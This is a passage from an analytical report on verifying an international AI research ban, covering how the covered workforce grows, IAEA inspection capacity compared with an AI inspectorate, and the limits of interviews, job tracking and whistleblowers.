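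S ∝ (C^(b−a) − M^(b−a)) / (a − b),

or S ∝ ln(M/C) when a equals b. The total can no longer fall, because each new organisation adds people and the existing ones lose nobody.

Suppose the capability initially requires a tenth of the largest developer's compute, the requirement falls tenfold a year, and the largest compute budget stays constant. The workforce would then grow as follows, relative to its starting size.

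| a | b | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 14.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.9 |

When b is close to a, the workforce grows by roughly the same number of people each year instead of the same percentage. When b is larger than a, the workforce approaches a ceiling, here about twice its starting size. So an agreement that covers everyone employed where the capability is within reach must cover more people each year, but the yearly increase could range from a few per cent to a doubling or more.

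These totals include organisations that have no interest in a run, and the staff on actual runs grows much more slowly.

The largest developers have also been hiring quickly for reasons unrelated to any fixed capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that total staff at the frontier companies grew by a factor of two to three each year from 2023 to 2025. An agreement that stopped frontier training would remove much of the reason for this hiring.

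### People who keep their skills

A bankrupt AI company can no longer train a model, but its former engineers still know how. The people who could do the work if they had chips therefore outnumber those now employed to do it, and their number doesn't fall when a company closes.

Imagine that 5,000 people work on restricted research, and that each year 10% of them leave and newcomers take their places. The workforce stays the same size, but a list of everyone who has ever belonged to it gains 500 names a year and doubles in ten years. If people come off the list five years after they leave, it levels off at 7,500. In general it settles at

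W(1 + qT),

where W is the current workforce, q is the share who leave each year and T is the number of years a leaver stays on the list. Without a rule for removal, T lasts until death, and the list grows for decades.

Falling compute requirements increase the number of people who can reach a fixed AI capability, even if nobody learns new skills. An engineer who can manage a single server but not a large cluster cannot reach the capability while it needs 3,250 chips, but can once it needs eight.

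The MIRI draft has a rule for ending the monitoring of chip plants but none for ending the monitoring of people. When a plant closes or changes its use, monitoring ends once the technical body has overseen the process to its satisfaction. Scher and colleagues cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which allowed inspections of former missile factories for thirteen years. Inspectors who can confirm that a plant has no machines left have no comparable way to confirm that an engineer has forgotten how to train a model.

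Even in a fast-moving field, old skills mostly keep their value for reaching a fixed capability, because a method that was good enough in 2025 will still be good enough in 2035, on cheaper chips. An effective research ban would preserve their value even longer, since few people would be developing anything better.

The better argument for a removal rule is that inspectors have limited time, and somebody who left the field ten years ago is an unlikely recruit for a secret project. For example, a rule could replace interviews with a yearly statement of employment after three years and end all duties after eight. Unlike lifelong monitoring, a removal rule would also give researchers a reason to leave the field. Barnett warns in *The Closing Window* that researchers might move to states that refuse to cooperate with tracking, so years spent in such a state shouldn't count towards removal.

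### How much time a research ban would buy

The draft agreement would try to slow the fall in compute requirements itself. Sixteen H100s, the most that an owner could leave undeclared, perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP a year at half precision and 40% of peak speed. That is a fifth of the 10^24 FLOP at which the draft prohibits training. (MIRI's estimate of two years to reach 10^24 assumes faster 8-bit arithmetic.)

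If methods improve threefold a year, a capability that needs 10^24 FLOP today will come within the yearly output of those sixteen chips in log(5)/log(3), or about 1.5, years. At tenfold a year, it will take about eight months. If restrictions cut research effort to 10% of its earlier level and progress slowed in proportion, the same change would take about 15 years in the threefold case and seven in the tenfold case.

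The ban would also slow the growth in staff. Required compute would fall 1.12-fold a year instead of threefold. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, the simple formula then gives staff growth of 3% a year instead of 39%.

For an inspectorate, the date on which the capability fits on an undeclared cluster probably matters more than this percentage. Until then, a secret project must hide a larger cluster or train for more than a year, and the people to watch are mostly those who have worked on large training runs. Afterwards, one or two people with a pair of servers might be enough. The relevant group could then grow from thousands to millions without a matching change in the number of AI researchers.

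A single invention could also bring that date forward suddenly. Another advance as large as the transformer, which cut compute requirements by an estimated factor of 7.2, would more than close the fivefold gap.

### Whether progress slows in proportion to effort

The 10% is the upper end of Scher's speculative guess of 1–10%, which he says depends on how credible enforcement is. The guess is about effort, so turning it into a rate of progress requires a further assumption.

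A standard economic model of research makes that assumption explicit:

g = θ·R^λ·A^(−β).

Here g is the yearly growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort, A is the efficiency already achieved, and θ is a constant. If growth is proportional to research effort, λ is 1 and β is 0. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calls λ the "stepping-on-toes" parameter. When it is below 1, researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, so losing most of them reduces progress by a smaller proportion. A positive β means ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

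Cunningham and colleagues estimate λ/β by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort. They take both to be about threefold a year, which makes the ratio 1. So past progress has depended on growing research effort, and a fixed number of researchers would have achieved less and less. The estimate is rough because the companies don't publish how they divide their research spending.

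The table shows how long the fivefold gap would take to close if efficiency was improving threefold a year before the ban and effort then stayed constant at its new level. The λ value of 0.5 is only an example.

| Assumption | λ | β | Effort at 10% | Effort at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress is proportional to effort | 1 | 0 | 15 years | 150 years |
| Researchers duplicate work | 0.5 | 0 | 5 years | 15 years |
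| Ideas get harder to find | 1 | 1 | 36 years | 360 years |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7 years | 23 years |

The last two rows match the estimated ratio of 1. Fifteen years is therefore a reasonable middle value if effort falls to 10%, but 5 or 36 years would fit the model equally well. The estimates of over a century shouldn't be taken literally, since they depend on enforcement holding for generations and on nobody making an unusually large discovery.

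*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) examines a related question, which is how slower compute growth affects growth in the length of task that AI can complete. In its model, halving compute growth halves task-length growth if growth in research staff also slows, and reduces it by about 45% if staff growth doesn't slow. But a ban would be a much larger change than the one modeled, because it would cut the level of effort and stop its growth.

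### Research on eight chips

A ban looks less promising given the hardware that research needs. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute behind the experiments in each original paper. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would limiting total operations to the amount used to train GPT-2.

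The experiments for the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine with eight P100s. One H100, a much newer chip, could do the same computation in about 28 hours at 40% of its peak speed. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and can be tested without a large training run. Some of these nine still need a lot of hardware. The paper on ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's memory between chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

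Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This doesn't contradict Scher's guess of 1–10%, but that guess depends heavily on people refusing to break the law and investors withdrawing their money. If a ban stopped only the research that needs more than eight H100s, and the other half of the innovations had produced half of the progress, the fivefold gap would close in about three years instead of 15.

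Small clusters may achieve less than this. The study counts innovations without measuring how much each one saved, and it leaves out failed experiments and most later tests at large scale, where, as Scher notes, many promising ideas fail. Compute requirements are also rising. Among innovations that took significant compute, the operations used grew 2.5-fold a year, and if the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s. Progress may also be slower at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the work by Gundlach's team as showing progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. At 1.5-fold a year, the gap takes four years to close even without a ban.

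On the other hand, Barnett expects researchers with little compute to use it more carefully, stop poor experiments earlier and look for methods that suit small models. Those are the methods most useful to a covert project. The study also excludes post-training, where experiments have often needed less compute.

AI agents could replace some of the lost effort too. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration, with no growth in staff or compute, if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the figure has been 9% since the launch of coding agents and is rising. Below 15%, progress should slow for a small group with a fixed number of chips. If the figure rises above 15%, a ban on human research could lose much of its effect wherever capable agents have access to unmonitored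 chips.

### The case for adapting instead

Some researchers think governments should expect a capability to spread and use the time before it does to build defences, rather than try to keep covering everyone who can reach it. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls that time an "adaptation buffer", and Heim and Pilz call it a "critical period" in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*.

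The largest developers usually reach a dangerous capability first, so they can warn governments and build defensive tools with their stronger models before others catch up. Their larger budgets also let them run more copies of these models. A cybersecurity system could find software flaws and help fix them before weaker models can exploit them. By the time a small company reaches the capability, the leader has better tools for defending against it, but also a more dangerous capability of its own.

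The length of this period depends on how fast compute requirements fall. If a capability first requires 10^26 FLOP, sixteen H100s can reach it in a year once the required compute has fallen 500-fold. That takes 5.7 years if requirements fall threefold a year, 2.7 years at tenfold and 2.1 years at twentyfold. If someone publishes or steals the model's parameters, the period may be close to zero.

Adaptation would spare most people from monitoring. Officials would concentrate on a few leading developers, whose staff are easy to identify, instead of monitoring ever smaller teams as they gain the capability. The last people to gain it are the hardest to find, so each extension of coverage costs more and probably catches a smaller share of them. Defences work even against people inspectors haven't identified.

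Scher and colleagues consider defences valuable but insufficient. Their main example of a technology that may favour the attacker too heavily for defence to be feasible is biological weapons. Even where defence is possible, it may come too late. It might be possible to secure all critical infrastructure against AI-assisted hacking, but models able to attack it are likely to exist before that work is finished. Superintelligence might also create new threats, such as advanced nanotechnology or new forms of psychological manipulation. They think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too difficult to defend against. They don't demonstrate this, but a government could be less confident than they are and still have reason to worry.

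The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because Heim and Pilz accept that governments may sometimes need to buy time by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute, and they want early action against capabilities that favour the attacker. Adaptation works only if a defence exists and people can put it in place soon enough. It looks promising against AI that finds software flaws, although hospitals and small companies may take years to install the fixes. It looks much weaker against AI that designs pathogens. No known defence would be adequate against superintelligence as MIRI imagines it, so the draft tries to prevent anyone from building it.

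Temporary coverage and adaptation work well together when society can defend against a capability. A ban that stretched 1.5 years to 15 would give defenders ten times as long to prepare. The draft would still let them use existing models to look for flaws, but it would deny them the stronger models that Heim and Pilz rely on. Once independent tests showed that the defences worked, governments could end the monitoring and remove people from the list, because their skills would no longer pose a serious danger.

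## Has the IAEA's inspectorate kept up with its growing workload?

If the workforce covered by an agreement grows every year, the inspectorate must either grow too or check more people with the same staff. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has faced a mild version of this problem for years. The sites and material it inspects increase by one or two per cent a year, while its safeguards staff has shrunk slightly. It has still mostly kept up its visits to declared sites, but it has made slower progress in ruling out secret nuclear activity, and since 2025 it has lost track of Iran's most sensitive material.

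### What inspectors check

Safeguards are the technical measures the IAEA uses to check that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and several regional treaties oblige states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, as Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* explains. Under a comprehensive agreement, a state declares all its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, and inspectors compare the operators' records with what they find. They count and measure material, take samples, check seals, and confirm that each plant matches its declared design. The five nuclear-armed states recognised by the NPT offer only selected facilities for inspection.

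These checks can show that declared material is missing, but they reveal little about a plant that a state never declared. Iraq's secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War, made this weakness obvious. In response, the Model Additional Protocol of 1997 gave the IAEA more information and wider access in states that accept it. Inspectors can enter a location at 24 hours' notice, and sometimes at two hours', according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on safeguards activities in 2019*. They can also take environmental samples, which may contain traces of undeclared work.

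If a state has both agreements in force, the IAEA can eventually draw a "broader conclusion" that all of the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024). Otherwise it vouches only for the material the state declared. For 2025, it reached the broader conclusion for 75 of the 138 states with both agreements, according to Sada Elbalad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*. It was still evaluating whether the other 63 had undeclared material or activities. The total was 72 in 2020, so it rose by only three in five years.

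### Workload and resources since 2018

The IAEA measures nuclear material in significant quantities, each roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For highly enriched uranium, one significant quantity is an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Sites in the table include nuclear facilities and other places that customarily use nuclear material.

| | 2018 | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 | Yearly growth to 2023 |
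|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States with agreements in force | 183 | 184 | 190 | 190 | 0.8% |
| Sites | 1,314 | 1,321 | 1,367 | Over 1,400 | 0.8% |
| Significant quantities | 212,814 | 221,432 | 235,939 | | 2.1% |
| In-field verifications | 3,011 | 2,856 | 3,136 | Nearly 3,000 | 0.8% |
| Days in the field | 13,612 | 12,767 | 14,302 | | 1.0% |
| Safeguards staff | | 875 | 848 | | −1.0% |
| Regular budget (€ million) | | 145 | 162 | | 3.8% |
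| Voluntary funds (€ million) | | 27 | 28 | | 1.2% |
| Verifications per site | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 0.0% |
| Field days per site | 10.4 | 9.7 | 10.5 | | 0.2% |

The figures for 2018 come from an IAEA brochure on the American Nuclear Society's website, and those for 2020 and 2023 from the IAEA's yearly fact sheets. For 2025, Sada Elbalad gives the numbers of states and sites, and Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) also gives the number of verifications. Growth is measured from 2018, except for staff and money, which are measured from 2020.

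A verification can be an inspection, a check of a plant's design or a short-notice visit. Inspections made up 2,179 of the nearly 3,000 verifications in 2019, according to *IAEA Nuclear Oversight Grew in 2019* (Davenport, 2020). The IAEA counts travel and rest as days in the field, so inspectors spend fewer than ten days a year at a typical site.

The pandemic makes 2020 a poor starting point for measuring inspection effort. Inspectors spent 2,362 days in quarantine that year, on top of their days in the field. The IAEA (2021) equated the nearly 1,900 quarantine days between March and November with losing seven inspectors for those months. By 2021, field days had risen above their pre-pandemic level.

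The regular budget grew 12% from 2020 to 2023, but consumer prices in the euro area rose by about 17%, so the budget's purchasing power probably declined. Staff per 100 sites fell from 66 to 62.

The number of inspectors has hardly changed. The 2018 brochure gives about 275, and a later IAEA brochure, published when 190 states had agreements, gives "over 275". heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives 350, perhaps because it counts other staff who carry out inspections. With 275 inspectors, the 14,302 field days of 2023 average 52 days each. Inspectors also prepare visits, review data and write reports, so shortening a visit saves only part of the work it involves.

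The inspectorate kept up through 2024, measured by effort per site. That year, the IAEA carried out over 3,150 verifications at more than 1,380 sites. In 2025 it carried out about 5% fewer verifications at slightly more sites. Lost access in Iran probably explains some of the drop.

The workload is smaller than the number of states suggests. More than half have a small quantities protocol, which reduces routine obligations for states with little or no nuclear material. A state that joins the system, as Timor-Leste did in the year to June 2025, may add almost no inspection work, while one new fuel plant can need permanent equipment and many visits.

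### Doing more with the same inspectors

Equipment replaces some inspection visits. A camera can record a store of spent fuel all year, and an intact seal shows that nobody has opened a container since the last check. Sensors at many facilities send their data directly to the IAEA, so inspectors don't have to travel to collect it and can find out early if a device is failing. The number of facilities monitored this way rose from 137 in 2018 to 165 in 2023. That is almost 4% a year, several times faster than the growth in the number of sites.

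The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes newer ways to save labour. A laser curtain can detect anyone entering a storage area, so inspectors do not have to seal every cask inside it. Image-recognition software, which the Agency has authorised for use at seven Canadian facilities, greatly reduces the time inspectors spend reviewing camera footage. A partly autonomous robot checks spent fuel underwater. In Ukraine, where the war has limited inspectors' access, cameras, seals and sensors have helped the IAEA keep track of material between visits.

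The equipment is expensive to maintain. The safeguards department has about 55,600 registered items, which cost over €259 million, and it expects replacements from the late 2020s to need more money than states have historically contributed. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* explains that the regular budget covers core work such as inspections, while new capabilities depend heavily on voluntary contributions. The methods that let a fixed staff cover more sites therefore rely on less secure funding.

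Random inspections get more deterrence from each visit. Suppose inspectors visit a plant every six months on known dates, and a theft of material would stay visible for five months. An operator could hide it between two visits. If the inspectors instead decide at random each month, with a one-in-six chance of coming, they still make two visits a year on average, but the chance of at least one visit during those five months is

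1 − (5/6)^5 = 60%.

The numbers are invented, but they show why unpredictability can replace some visits. Short notice has a similar advantage, because it leaves little time to hide anything. But the IAEA uses its rights to short-notice access under the Additional Protocol sparingly. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*, it made 140 such visits in 2017 and 183 in 2018. It made 149 in 2019.

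The IAEA also saves effort by planning inspections for a whole state instead of applying the same schedule to every facility of a given type. A team of evaluators first identifies the paths by which the state could acquire material for a weapon, such as diverting declared material, misusing a declared plant or building a secret one. The team then estimates how long each path would take and classes it as near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) or long term (five years or more). It sets higher detection goals for short paths and those that involve the most sensitive material. Finally, it chooses the inspections and other checks needed to meet the goals, using one visit for several purposes where it can.

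By the end of 2018, the IAEA had such plans for 130 states, which held 97% of the nuclear material under comprehensive agreements (IAEA, *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018*, 2019). It later revised the method and had applied the new version to 45 states by June 2025. Almost all of those states could expect the same number of visits or fewer. The IAEA acknowledges that the method had to fit within the department's existing resources, so the reduction is not independent evidence that fewer visits are enough.

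Finally, the inspectorate can stay small because others do most of the bookkeeping. Operators record what enters and leaves their plants, national authorities collect the records, and the IAEA checks them. In the year to June 2025, the agency trained more than 358 experts from 147 states in safeguards work, more people than it has inspectors.

### The objection to planning by state

Russia and several other member states objected in the early 2010s that planning inspections state by state gave the IAEA's staff too much discretion. Inspectors had previously applied much the same criteria to every facility of a given type, so a government could see whether it was being treated like its neighbours. Under the new approach, two states with similar reactors might receive different numbers of visits because the staff had judged them differently. Critics also feared that the staff would rely on intelligence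 from rival governments.

The IAEA answered with a long clarification in 2014 and has since tried to make the judgements more uniform. Experts from the European Commission and 13 states, including Russia and the United States, helped it define a model secret facility, with standard times for processing a significant quantity of material. Evaluators now use these times to estimate how long a path would take. The IAEA argues that common detection goals let it "differentiate between States without discrimination", because any differences depend on each state's technical abilities, its agreement and the conclusions already drawn about it.

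This answers the criticism of inconsistency well, but only partly answers the criticism that evaluators have too much discretion. Evaluators still choose the checks and how often to make them, and the committees that review each plan belong to the same department. The revised method also does not yet apply to states without the broader conclusion, where judgements about secret activity matter most.

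An AI inspectorate that planned this way would face a stronger version of the objection. Nuclear experts can roughly agree on how long a plant of known design takes to enrich uranium. There is far less agreement about how fast AI compute requirements fall, so officials could justify very different levels of inspection for the same state. Fixed rules accepted by both the United States and China would waste some effort, but each government could check that inspectors were following them.

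### Unpaid dues and lost access

The IAEA's finances worsened in 2025. States owed it roughly €135 million in overdue contributions, enough to threaten operations and payroll, according to AllMind AI's summary of what appears to be the Director General's statement to the board that November. The figure deserves some caution because the summary is machine-written. It covers the whole organisation, not just safeguards, and equals about a third of the €384 million annual budget that heise online gives. When states pay late, the agency can lack money for inspectors' travel even though its budget has been approved.

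More money would not have prevented the breakdown of IAEA inspections in Iran. In June 2025, Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear facilities. The IAEA (2025) told its board that by November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites but still had no access to those that had been attacked. On 2 February 2026, Iran wrote that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026). Renewed fighting stopped all inspections later that month.

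Inspectors returned to Iran at the start of June to check the nuclear power plant at Bushehr. They had visited no other declared facility since February, and they had not visited any of the facilities attacked in 2025 for almost a year. The IAEA (2026) has therefore lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record of where declared material is. It can probably never fully reconstruct that record from later visits alone.

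The missing record covers 440.9 kilograms of Iran's uranium enriched up to 60%, according to Azatutyun's *ԱԷՄԳ-ն չի կարողանում ստուգել Իրանի ուրանի պաշարների հետ կապված իրավիճակը*, which relays an Associated Press report. The IAEA could not give the current size, composition or location of the stock. That amount contains up to about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA (2025) aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month.

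Ten significant quantities are about 0.004% of all the material under safeguards, so an inspectorate can check almost everything on its list and still miss what matters most. An AI agreement could have the same problem if inspectors interviewed thousands of employees at well-known companies but could not reach one team that a government was protecting.

Outside analysts have also found the IAEA's account of Iran incomplete. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group, complained that the June report gave much less detail about the uranium's location than Director General Rafael Grossi had given journalists. The report also omitted several other sites where the material might be buried. Governments that rely on an inspectorate need to know what it has failed to check, especially when the inspected state controls access.

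### What the comparison leaves out

The IAEA's workload is easier to define than an AI inspectorate's would be. Inspectors can measure the mass of uranium and plutonium, which are held at some 1,400 known sites, most of which stay in the same place for decades. An AI inspectorate would have to keep track of people, who change jobs, move abroad and learn new skills. The IAEA's "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material needed for a weapon, also stays the same from year to year, while the compute needed to reach a fixed AI capability falls. If the amount of uranium needed for a weapon fell by two-thirds every year, the IAEA would soon have to inspect many more sites, even if no one produced any more uranium.

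Its slow growth in resources would not suit a fast-growing workload. Suppose the covered workforce grows 1.4-fold a year, roughly what the best guesses about budgets and team sizes imply when compute requirements fall threefold, and the inspectorate's budget grows 3.8% a year, as the IAEA's regular budget did. The effort available per person after t years, compared with the start, would be

(1.038 / 1.4)^t.

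The inspection time available for each person would fall to 74% of its starting level after one year, 41% after three and 22% after five. Inspectors who began by spending eight hours a year on each person could spend less than two after five years. To prevent this decline, they would have to become 35% more productive every year. The IAEA's significant quantities per field day, a crude measure of productivity, rose about 1% a year from 2018 to 2023.

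If a research ban slowed workforce growth to 3% a year, the same budget growth would be just enough to keep up, provided inflation did not offset it. The ban's success may therefore matter more to inspectors than any new inspection method.

Governments could also pay for faster growth than the IAEA's. The IAEA spent €190 million on safeguards in 2023, including voluntary funds. That is about 2% of what Anthropic alone later spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter. Governments that feared AI enough to sign a treaty could easily afford a larger inspectorate, but they might not keep paying for it, given the IAEA's unpaid dues.

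Recruitment could limit the inspectorate's growth more than money does. The IAEA's introductory course for inspectors lasts six months, and 11 people completed it in the year to June 2025. A corps of 275 would need 110 more inspectors to grow by 40% in a year, ten times as many as completed the course, plus replacements for anyone who left.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari add in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that AI companies would compete for the same people. They put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) at $80,000–130,000 a year. Senior engineers at frontier AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying 275 inspectors $500,000 each would cost $137.5 million, most of the IAEA's regular budget for safeguards. An AI inspectorate would need enough frontier engineers to recognise when a researcher's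 explanation makes no sense, though it would not need one on every visit.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also point out that the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would often have to judge what a system can do as well as whether it is present. Inspection procedures for chemical weapons have stayed largely the same since 1997, but AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so AI inspectors would need regular retraining. The OPCW, which inspects for chemical weapons, already loses experienced staff because it limits their service to seven years.

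A study based on a database of 33 arms-control treaties concludes that a multilateral AI agreement should have its own inspectorate, which should rely first on continuous monitoring and use visits as a backup. Inspectors from international bodies have used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by states to check each other. The proposed monitoring network would track electricity use, chip exports and cloud services, and an anomaly could trigger an inspection automatically. Automatic triggers would avoid a known weakness of challenge inspections, which states seldom request when the suspected violator has a powerful ally.

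This would work well for large data centres, where cameras, seals and meters could save as much labour as they do at nuclear plants. It would do little about small clusters, because sixteen H100s and their servers draw only about 20 kilowatts, roughly the load of two or three home car chargers, which is too little to stand out in grid data. AI inspectors would also have much less time to react than nuclear inspectors. The IAEA treats a two-year path to a weapon as near term, but a team with a small cluster might finish its training run in weeks or even a day.

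## Can interviews, job tracking and whistleblowers keep pace?

A colleague, a technician or a spouse may know about an AI project that is too small for inspectors to find through its chips. Under an agreement that monitors people, inspectors try to learn what these people know. Interviews and job tracking get weaker as the covered workforce grows, because inspectors have to spread their effort over more people. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a project rather than on the size of the covered workforce, but fewer people know about each project as training takes less compute.

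Article IX of the draft agreement relies on interviews, employment tracking and embedded auditors. Scher later listed 28 mechanisms. Eight target covert projects, twelve target declared organisations, five check how declared chips are used, and three are meant to stop models, methods and data from spreading. He ranks the mechanisms within each group by an informal judgement of costs and benefits, placing whistleblowers first and interviews fourth among those for covert projects.

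Two longer reports differ on how well verification that relies on people would work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of verification, three of which rely on personnel: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance alone, though they say it is unclear how effective these three would be. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think monitoring the relevant people is "likely infeasible". They expect interviews and whistleblowing to help when the stakes are low but to fail when a state badly wants to hide something.

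The two reports disagree less than they seem to, because Baker and his colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Such projects typically involve hundreds of people. Their case for personnel-based methods no longer applies once a capability fits on a single server.

### Interviews

An interview can expose a violation that nobody meant to report. Two members of a secret team may give different accounts of the same month, or a researcher may know suspiciously little about the job he claims to have. Baker and colleagues think that people who agree to lie may struggle to do it convincingly. But the inspected state largely controls whom inspectors meet, and it can keep witnesses away or give secret work only to people it trusts.

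A reliable lie detector would help, but none exists. The CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) require polygraph examinations of all their personnel, although scientists have not established that polygraphs work as a screening tool. Scher would fund research into better methods and thinks even a weak signal could justify further investigation. Baker and his colleagues decline to recommend such research because governments could abuse the results.

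A simple calculation shows how the size of the covered workforce matters. Suppose that 200 inspectors work in pairs and each pair holds 180 interviews a year, for a total of 18,000. They choose people at random, see nobody twice in a year, and have a 30% chance of exposing a violator whom they interview. All of these inputs are assumptions, and the 30% is a guess. If v violators are hidden among N covered people, the chance of exposing at least one in a year is

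1 − (1 − 0.3 × 18,000/N)^v.

| Covered people | Ten violators | Three violators |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 68% | 29% |
| 500,000 | 10% | 3% |

The inspectorate would need 2,000 inspectors to get back to 68% with 500,000 people. If each inspector earns $130,000 a year, the top of the range for international inspectors, an interview costs about $1,400 in salaries, before travel and interpreters. The annual salary bill would rise from $26 million to $260 million. Governments could afford that, but recruiting the inspectors would be much harder than paying them.

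The 68% depends heavily on the 30% chance that an interview exposes a violator. If that chance is only 10%, the 68% falls to 31%. Anyone designing such a regime could estimate the chance cheaply by asking volunteers to hide a mock project from experienced interviewers.

False alarms are a bigger problem. If 1% of innocent people seem suspicious, 18,000 interviews a year produce about 180 false leads. With ten violators among 50,000 people, those interviews expose about one violator a year. With ten among 500,000, they expose about one every nine years and still produce about 180 false leads a year. Weak lie detection would have the same imbalance, which is a good reason to agree with Baker and his colleagues on polygraphs.

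The calculation also holds only if the violators are on the list and turn up for their interviews. That may be true of rogue engineers at a declared company, but a government running a secret project can keep its staff off the list or away from the interviews. A yearly chance of detection offers little protection against a training run that takes a week, since an interview months later might identify the culprits but would not remove the model.

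### Job tracking

Inspectors can use job tracking to find people who disappear from employment records. If thirty engineers who know how to train large models leave their employers in the same quarter and no new employer reports hiring them, inspectors have a reason to ask where they went. The method costs little per person because governments already hold tax and payroll records, but following up on unexplained gaps is expensive. If 1% of covered people had such a gap each year, inspectors would have 500 cases among 50,000 people and 5,000 among 500,000.

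The agreement's halt to frontier research would put many specialists out of work at once, so at first thousands of innocent people would show the pattern that inspectors were looking for. Later, employment records would miss anyone who kept an ordinary job and trained a model in the evenings. A state could also invent jobs for its secret staff, and foreign inspectors would have trouble proving that a payroll was false.

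The continuous vetting of Americans with security clearances shows how much automation can expand this kind of check. By late 2021, the Defense Department had enrolled all of its roughly 3.6 million clearance holders. Computers search criminal, financial and other records for warning signs, and analysts review the alerts. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs the system, charges a few dollars a month per person. At $3 a month, vetting 3.6 million people would cost about $130 million a year. The agency has more than 10,000 employees and contractors, most of whom do other work, such as full background investigations. Even if all of them worked on vetting, each would cover around 360 people. By comparison, the 200 inspectors in the interview example would each cover 250 people in the smaller workforce and 2,500 in the larger one.

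A large workforce alone therefore need not make job tracking unworkable, at least within one country. But continuous vetting looks for arrests, debts and similar trouble, and an engineer who secretly trains a model may have none of these. It also missed Jack Teixeira, an airman with a top-secret clearance who posted classified documents in online chat groups in 2022 and 2023. International tracking would be weaker still, because each government would have to trust its rivals' records.

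Scher and colleagues use the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) as their precedent for job tracking. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set it up in the early 1990s, when many former Soviet weapons scientists had lost their incomes and might have sold their skills abroad. It paid them to do civilian research, and the funders could visit and audit the projects. Over roughly two decades, it spent more than $800 million on projects involving about 70,000 scientists, or about $11,000 per scientist in total. Its secretariat had at most a few hundred people.

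The ISTC kept in touch with so many people cheaply because they wanted its money. The same approach would cost far more in AI. Paying 5,000 frontier engineers $500,000 each would cost $2.5 billion a year, a quarter of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in three recent months. That could be a reasonable price for keeping the most capable people in permitted work, but paying 500,000 people at the same rate would cost an absurd $250 billion a year. The centre also depended on Russia's consent, and it moved to Kazakhstan after Russia withdrew.

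### Whistleblowers

Inspectors who rely on whistleblowers don't need to pick the right person to question. If n people know about a violation and each has an independent chance q of reporting it in a year, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

The formula does not include the size of the covered workforce, so a secret shared by twenty people is as likely to come out in a workforce of 500,000 as in one of 50,000. This assumes that someone has the capacity to sort real reports from false ones.

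The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate q in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016) from three secrets that had come out: the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, faulty forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. His lowest estimate, the one most favourable to the conspirators, was about four leaks per million people per year. The FBI case gives a much higher rate of one leak per 3,000 people per year, since he took it to involve about 500 people for six years.

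The table compares these two rates with the invented 5% used earlier to illustrate the risk of a report.

| People who know | Four in a million | One in 3,000 | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.08% | 6% | Over 99% |
| 20 | 0.008% | 0.7% | 64% |
| 2 | 0.0008% | 0.07% | 10% |

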